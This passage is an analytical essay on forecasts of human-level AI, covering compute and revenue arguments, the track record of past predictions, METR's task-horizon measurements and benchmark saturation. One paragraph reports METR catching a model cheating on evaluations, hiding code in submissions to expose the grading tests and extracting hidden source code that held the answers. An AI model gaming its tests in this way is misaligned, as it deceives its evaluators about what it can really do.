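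For the same reason, he expects AI workers to need a lot of computing power, at least at first. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic and a thousand at translation, but by less than ten at open-ended web research. Suppose one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all the world's Nvidia data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to about four million of the world's eight billion human brains. Erdil projected that by 2045 falling prices and $10 trillion a year of spending would provide ten times the computing power of all human brains. Just matching all human brains would require the stock of chips to grow 2,000-fold, or double 11 times. At one doubling a year, that would happen around the end of 2035, so his later date depends on investment slowing down.

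His argument from revenue concerns exactly that. He estimated the world's wages for remote work at $20 trillion a year and took that as the level AI revenue would reach when AI could do all of it. Nvidia's revenue would need about seven doublings. If each took a year, the wait would be seven years. Erdil expected the growth rate to fall by about 30 per cent with each doubling. In that case, each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before, and seven take 26 years:

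1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 ≈ 26

His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled ten times in the 1990s but at most twice, after inflation, in the next 25 years. Revenue is an awkward measure here, though, because Nvidia's sales show how much companies spend on AI, and a speculative boom could raise that spending even if AI automated nothing.

The slowdown hasn't happened so far. Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported that the company's quarterly revenue grew 106 per cent over the year. The linear trend since 2023 that Erdil had noticed would have given about 43 per cent. Restarting his slowing curve from the new figure gives full automation of remote work in about 2042, compared with 2051 when the curve starts from early 2025. This doesn't refute his case, but each further year of doubling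 would bring the date several years closer.

Erdil has admitted that he was too pessimistic about AI revenue. In 2023 he thought the leading AI companies might have revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, but if they are right, OpenAI entered that range in three years. Its revenue is still well below the $500 billion that Besiroglu said would substantially change his mind. Erdil has shortened his timelines accordingly. *AI Timelines* gives his median in November 2023 as forty years until AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. For a similar milestone, Erdil said thirty years in March 2025 and about twenty in April. Barnett asked why he didn't move all the way to shorter dates, since a forecaster who keeps revising in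 one direction ought to be able to predict the next revision. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to suspect a bias.

AI has also become much better at independent work. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". A defender of Erdil's position can reply that programs are unusually easy to test. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubles its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 per cent, but limits its boldest predictions about software to large tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI could improve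 quickly at such tasks and still improve slowly at jobs where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

Critics of Erdil object that he pays too little attention to machines that think much faster and better than people. A society whose cleverest member had today's average intelligence and whose brains ran fifty times slower would surely invent things much more slowly than ours, and AI might give a future society a similar advantage over us. Erdil thinks a shortage of experiments and data would hold back even very clever researchers. But he called his arguments on this point "not very strong", and put the chance of a tenfold acceleration in AI software within a decade, without much extra hardware, at about 10 per cent.

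### Ord's slowdown after 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord also expects growth in computing power to slow. Discussing his series on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Some slowdown is almost unavoidable by the early 2030s. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending will be 77 per cent higher than in 2025. At that rate, they would be investing $10 trillion a year by 2031, the sum Erdil considered enormous even for the whole world in 2045. Spending was still rising fast in 2026, so Ord's prediction has not yet been tested.

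A slowdown in spending doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. The corrected version of Cotra's forecast reaches her medium-horizon anchor in 2031. If growth in effective computation fell back to her original, much slower rate at the start of 2028, the date would move only to 2034. It would move to about 2055 if spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, so that the fall in hardware prices she assumed was the only source of growth. Erdil suggests that spending and algorithms might slow together, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms and many of the best ones work only at very large scale. If he is right, Ord's slowdown could delay human-level AI by decades.

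### Almost no chance before 2035

The forum commenter who put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than one in 10,000 had three reasons. He was certain that human-like intelligence is not a present-day neural network scaled up a thousandfold. He thought the correct theory of intelligence must be complex, since researchers would probably have found a simple one long ago. And he considered it extremely unlikely that they would make all the necessary discoveries and build a working machine within nine years. He pointed out that four ambitious AI researchers, Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins, had completely different plans for reaching AGI.

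That disagreement is good evidence that nobody has a settled theory, but it can't justify odds of one in 10,000. Engineers sometimes build things that work before anyone can explain them, as with large language models. If someone gives only a 1 per cent chance that scaling up current methods is enough, and a 10 per cent chance that, if so, developers succeed by 2035, the odds are already one in 1,000, ten times higher than one in 10,000. The commenter also cited the physicist David Deutsch's argument that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it. This is a reason to doubt anyone who names a year, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is almost certain that the necessary discovery won't come in the next nine years.

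## How past predictions have fared

Nobody has yet built a machine that everyone accepts as human-level AI, so a predicted date for one can be shown to be too early but not yet too late. A list of expired dates will therefore make singularitarians look like habitual optimists, regardless of how often they err in each direction. Overly pessimistic forecasts can be identified only among smaller predictions that have already come due, such as those about benchmark scores and company revenues.

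### Dates that have passed

Good thought that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) class an estimate he made in 1962 with those based simply on the predictor's feelings. One failed prediction made at little better than even odds doesn't count heavily against him, but it gives no reason to trust the method.

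Yudkowsky's 1996 date of 2021 at least came from a calculation, which Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website of failed predictions, quotes in part. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. If machines with human ability take over the designing, their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

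2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In Yudkowsky's calculation, computing speed becomes infinite four years after machines reach human ability. The calculation doesn't show when they will reach it, so he estimated that date from the trend in hardware. Hardware got faster, but the software needed to match human ability had not arrived by 2021. Yudkowsky has disavowed his early dates in favour of a broad spread of probability, and has since mostly avoided naming a year.

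The same website counts Vinge as wrong because he predicted in a 1993 paper that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That verdict is premature, because the window he gave in the same paper runs until 2030.

The forecast with the most exact date came from outside AI altogether. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The values that Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, gives for the curve come close to

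N(t) = 185 billion / (2026.87 − t)

where N is the population in year t. The population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. This is the kind of curve that Roodman later fitted to world output.

The forecast did well for three decades. It implied 2.8 billion people in 1960, when there were 3 billion, and 5 billion in 1990, a level the world had passed by 1987. But it implied 26.6 billion in 2020. When the predicted day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

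Von Foerster and his students allowed a margin of five and a half years either way, so their window nominally runs into 2032. That margin covered uncertainty about where the curve ended, but not the possibility that population growth would stop following it. Families chose to have fewer children, and the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Alexander's *1960* (2019) described this as the cancellation of a singularity, though he thought AI might revive the old pattern, and Roodman's date of 2047 requires such a revival.

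Short-range dates have failed as well. In 2022, Elon Musk gave 2029 as his date for AGI, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. He later predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. The next date to arrive is early 2027, from a prediction by Anthropic that Redwood Research gave about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

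### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A fair test of past predictions needs a large collection, because individual failures are easy to pick out after the event. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature systematically and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance if the predictor gave probabilities, and the median expert's answer for a survey. If a predictor had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

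Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common. Of the 95 dates, 34 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away to be proved wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering weak evidence that predictors really do prefer this range. The clustering probably doesn't come from predictors copying one another. In a discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong said that they very rarely referred to one another and that many dates seemed to be purely individual guesses.

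Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their waiting times looked much like all the others. This similarity is only limited evidence against the other predictions, because only shorter forecasts could have failed by then. A forecast made in 1990 for 2060, for example, could not have. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also notes that comparing failed predictions with all predictions isn't the same as comparing old ones with recent ones. It cites a survey by Donald Michie, whose 63 respondents seem to have been no more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

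The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's study, that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had a column for whether the prediction relied on expert authority, with 62 entries marked yes, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

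AI Impacts then removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions. It sorted the resulting 65 by the predictor's actual field. Armstrong calculated new shares for the same groups. The last column below covers predictions made since 2000 and comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Predictor | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
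|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

So predictions do differ with expertise, but the table can't show whether the difference comes from knowledge or self-selection. The last two medians are also based on only six predictions each.

Selection also matters because people who volunteer a date in public tend to have something exciting to announce, whereas a survey also reaches those who would have kept quiet. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates, and the typical difference was around a decade. Anyone who collects dates from interviews and essays should probably move them somewhat later.

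Predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times for AI, which lends some support to the old joke that it is always twenty years away. But in LessWrong's surveys, the median wait for the singularity was 76 years in 2013 and 16 years in 2024, so respondents weren't just repeating the same convenient number. Sixteen years is still at the edge of the range where past predictions clustered.

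### Rescue within the predictor's lifetime

Some suspect that people predict life-saving technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates fell around each colleague's seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, the editor of Wired, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

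If the law held, people considering cryonics would be relying on forecasts that mostly reflected the predictors' wish not to die. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. In its edited data, AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If predictors were choosing dates near the end of their own lives, older ones would have given much shorter waits.

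Both tests count against the strict version of the law, in which the date follows the predictor's lifespan. They don't rule out a looser version, in which people prefer dates they might live to see. Forecasters aged 30 and 40 who say "in twenty years" will both probably live to see the date, even if neither has thought about death. The clustering of predictions at 16 to 25 years ahead would by itself put many of them within the predictor's lifetime, so it is hard to tell whether forecasters choose their dates out of hope or habit.

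### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for others to check his record. He claimed that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right or, by another count, 127 of 147. *Assessing Kurzweil* compared these claims with independent assessments and concluded that he could not claim an accuracy above 50 per cent. The harshest set of assessors judged 30 per cent of the predictions true and 57 per cent false. Even 30 per cent is well above chance, because the predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions. The piece called him an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

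Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 did worse. The organiser of that exercise split them into 105 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale. Thirty-four people responded, and 24 of them rated every statement. They judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on about 10 per cent, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

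The markers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had instructions to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so a bold prediction earned no more credit than a safe one. Kurzweil got his highest mark for predicting that a human underclass would still exist. The markers unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual contact so realistic that people would often prefer it to meeting in person.

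One reader of the 2019 results wondered whether Kurzweil is right about what will happen but expects it to happen twice as fast as it does. If so, his 2005 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would come true in 2053, and his singularity would arrive in 2085 instead of 2045. But a correction based on all his predictions could easily make his AI dates less accurate, because his worst errors were about virtual reality, and AI has recently advanced much faster than virtual reality did.

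In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the bet's rules, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, which is far harder for a machine than a few minutes of chat.

### AI 2027 and errors in both directions

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because its story gives figures for particular months. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that specific hypotheses were valuable even if each was unlikely.

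*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) converts each result into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the AI 2027 scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The paper averages the results by category, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, doesn't dominate, and gets about 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

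Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, was slower than the story predicted. In the story, the best score rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those 138, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, so 85 was hardly a fair target. Revenue slightly exceeded the story's prediction, with OpenAI earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

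By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the pace at 70 to 90 per cent and used about 75 per cent as their working figure. They had dropped the oldest predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the rise from 65 per cent doesn't prove that progress sped up. In the story, China has pulled its AI projects together and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of either.

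The forecasters calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. These dates assume that the rest of the story will slip by the same proportion as the part already tested. Critics most doubt the untested part, in which AI takes over research. The forecasters also assessed their own predictions, although they published their calculations.

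People who expected fast progress have also underestimated it. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
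| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet their median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Skill at predicting AI a year ahead therefore gives little help in choosing between long-range dates, because people who agree about next year's benchmarks can still disagree completely about how much benchmarks matter.

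Established experts made larger errors in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March its figure for the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked clearly too low.

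Kokotajlo has changed his own dates by much more than his story has fallen behind schedule. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses his answers to other questions to estimate that his median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave an even chance that a point of no return would come by 2030, and by the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. If AGI arrives a few years after 2027, his 2018 forecast will still have been further off than his 2022 one.

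### Whether to name a date at all

Such large errors in both directions support people who refuse to give a date. Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expert judgment found that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. The arrival of the first human-level AI is a single event, and forecasters will learn whether they were right too late to improve their predictions. The paper also distinguishes grind, meaning a known amount of work, from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast based on trends in computing power treats AI as grind, so it depends on the argument that no further insight is needed.

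The paper called for much more uncertainty in every AI timeline. Armstrong followed his own advice in 2012 by giving an 80 per cent range of roughly 2017 to 2112.

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will warn people of AGI the way a fire alarm warns them of a fire. An alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish leaving the building. People close to a breakthrough can also badly misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Such stories are a biased sample, because people who correctly thought their goal was decades away left fewer anecdotes. But they show that even an insider's failure to see progress is weak evidence of a long wait. Yudkowsky concluded that not knowing when AGI will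 arrive is no reason to assume it is far away.

A single date can also do harm when people forget its margin of error. Pielke describes the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where forecasters predicted that the river would crest at 49 feet. Residents took comfort because they had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979. The river crested at 54 feet, and the damage came to $2 billion. The forecast was off by about 10 per cent, which was normal for such forecasts.

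But someone who refuses to name a date still has to decide how much to save and whether to pay for cryonics, and both decisions depend on some view of the odds. Even a very wide range of dates allows quite different odds. Armstrong's range for human-level AI is five to 100 years, with a 10 per cent chance that it comes sooner and a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't come by then. For someone who expects to live another thirty years, the chance of human-level AI within their lifetime is about 31 per cent if the remaining 80 per cent is spread evenly over the years, and about 58 per cent if it is spread evenly over each doubling of the wait, so that five to ten years is as likely as ten to twenty.

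Such a person needs a rough probability for each period, which doesn't require choosing a particular year. *Timeline of AI timelines* records that in 2021 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers both a later arrival and none at all. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 justifies earlier dates can raise the figures for 2036 and 2060 and keep the one for 2100.

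## Whether current AI progress supports an early date

How much to raise Karnofsky's figure for 2036 depends on whether recent progress is leading to human-level AI. Much of the argument is about METR's task horizon. People who expect an early date extend its trend for a few more years. Sceptics usually accept that the horizon has grown fast, but doubt that it reflects the daily work of a researcher or manager.

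### How METR measures the task horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff assembled software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours, and timed skilled people on many of them. emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip. A specialist needs about eight hours for it.

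AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each model tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the model runs for five hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time at METR's kind of task when a person would need five hours.

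| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
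| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for an early version of Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in three years.

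### From 16 hours to a working year

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts and which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR calculated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. A common compromise is about four months, which Kokotajlo adopted in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure for METR's original chart.

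Suppose human-level AI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, which is also what Kokotajlo now thinks an automated coder needs. Starting from 16 hours, the wait is

D · log₂(2000/16) ≈ 7D

where D is the doubling time. A stricter forecaster could demand 80 per cent success instead. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon at that level at four hours, so the wait becomes about nine doublings. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates for a working year:

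| Doubling time | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 131 days | September 2028 | May 2029 |
| 196 days | December 2029 | January 2031 |

The choice of trend moves the date by just over two years, and the stricter success rate adds six to 13 months. Raising the required task length from one working year to ten would add another 13 months at a doubling time of four months. None of these choices delays the date until the 2040s. Anyone who accepts that a long enough task horizon amounts to human-level AI, and that the trend will continue, should expect human-level AI by about 2031.

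So far the trend has continued. In November METR published results from a new collection of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. If that rate holds, starting from 40 hours in September, AI would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year by May 2028. The report's figures are second-hand and based on different tasks from the earlier series, so they are only a rough check, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

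### Noise, cheating and the 50 per cent bar

The recent horizons are very uncertain. David Rein of METR wrote of the result for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR ran out of hard tasks, and it needs plenty of tasks that a model can't do to find where the model starts to fail. Its 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks in the whole collection took 16 hours or longer.

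Noise of this kind affects the date less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Systematic errors in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) shifts the date by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary programmer, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

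Cheating is harder to correct for. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A company that wanted the work done would count them as failures, and undetected ones would make the model look more capable than it is.

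The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to the 50 per cent bar. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that reliability is the main problem with current AI and that a graph of tasks completed half the time doesn't address it. Requiring higher reliability can shorten the horizon greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both into the equation for the curve gives a β of about 0.58 and a horizon of about two minutes at 95 per cent success. METR hasn't measured that horizon, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate, but a figure of two minutes would make the five-hour one far less impressive.

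Succeeding half the time can be good enough if the results are easy to check. A company can run ten attempts at a piece of code, test them all and keep one that works. Nobody can do that with a research plan that takes a year to test, so Marcus's objection is much stronger for human-level AI than for automated coding.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them contrived and quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A computer can mark every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This conclusion goes too far, since the models that do better on these tasks are also the ones programmers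 choose to use. But it is still unclear how much better a model with a longer horizon on METR's tasks will do at real work.

Figures that OpenAI and Google have begun to publish from their own research work provide a more direct test. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's measurements would have given horizons of six to nine hours, 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster.

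Even a gap that size closes quickly if the horizon in real work doubles as fast as METR's. Sixteen minutes in October 2026 is about 13 doublings short of a working year, and at four months each they end in early 2031. Naam's more serious claim is that the real horizon is growing much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often its agents succeeded, by the time a person would need:

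| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate more than doubled on the longer tasks, but their failure rate on short tasks barely fell. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, using the midpoint of each range, therefore gives two very different growth rates. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. If these rates continued, the 50 per cent horizon would reach a working year in late 2030 and the 80 per cent horizon in about 2047.

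This calculation is fragile because it uses only two points for each month, and rounding in the published percentages could erase or double the small gain at 80 per cent. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff assigned harder tasks, the figures understate the progress. Still, reliability in daily use is the best evidence so far for a date later than METR's trend implies.

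Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. METR's November results also varied by task. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgement about what is worth doing or believing, which developers can't easily train by rewarding correct answers.

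METR has also tried comparing people and AI by cost, which avoids having to grade each task as a pass or fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial that used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and estimated the budget below which the AI was better value than human labour. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the contest's maintainer found many of the AI ideas unoriginal. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

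### The capability index and saturated benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many benchmarks, so it depends less on one organisation's choice of tasks. According to Epoch AI, the top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts recent growth at 14 points a year, while iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent task horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the usual estimate from METR's data.

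Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that slopes on such a scale mean little. Nobody has shown that the step from 125 to 130 is as large an improvement as the step from 160 to 165, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. If he is right, real ability could be speeding up or slowing down while the index grows steadily. The index is still useful for ranking models and for noticing if new ones stop beating old ones.

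Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It thought the main cause was probably AI's own contribution to the research. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

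The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) because a computer can check the answers.

New benchmarks now last months instead of years. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, which people can do without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in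 September 2026, on a corrected set of problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 disagreed, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, saying that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. Saturated benchmarks are good evidence against predictions that AI won't pass a specific test for decades. They are weaker evidence that AI can do a whole job, since AI passed these tests while OpenAI's agents still failed most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks their colleagues gave them.

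### Power, chips and money

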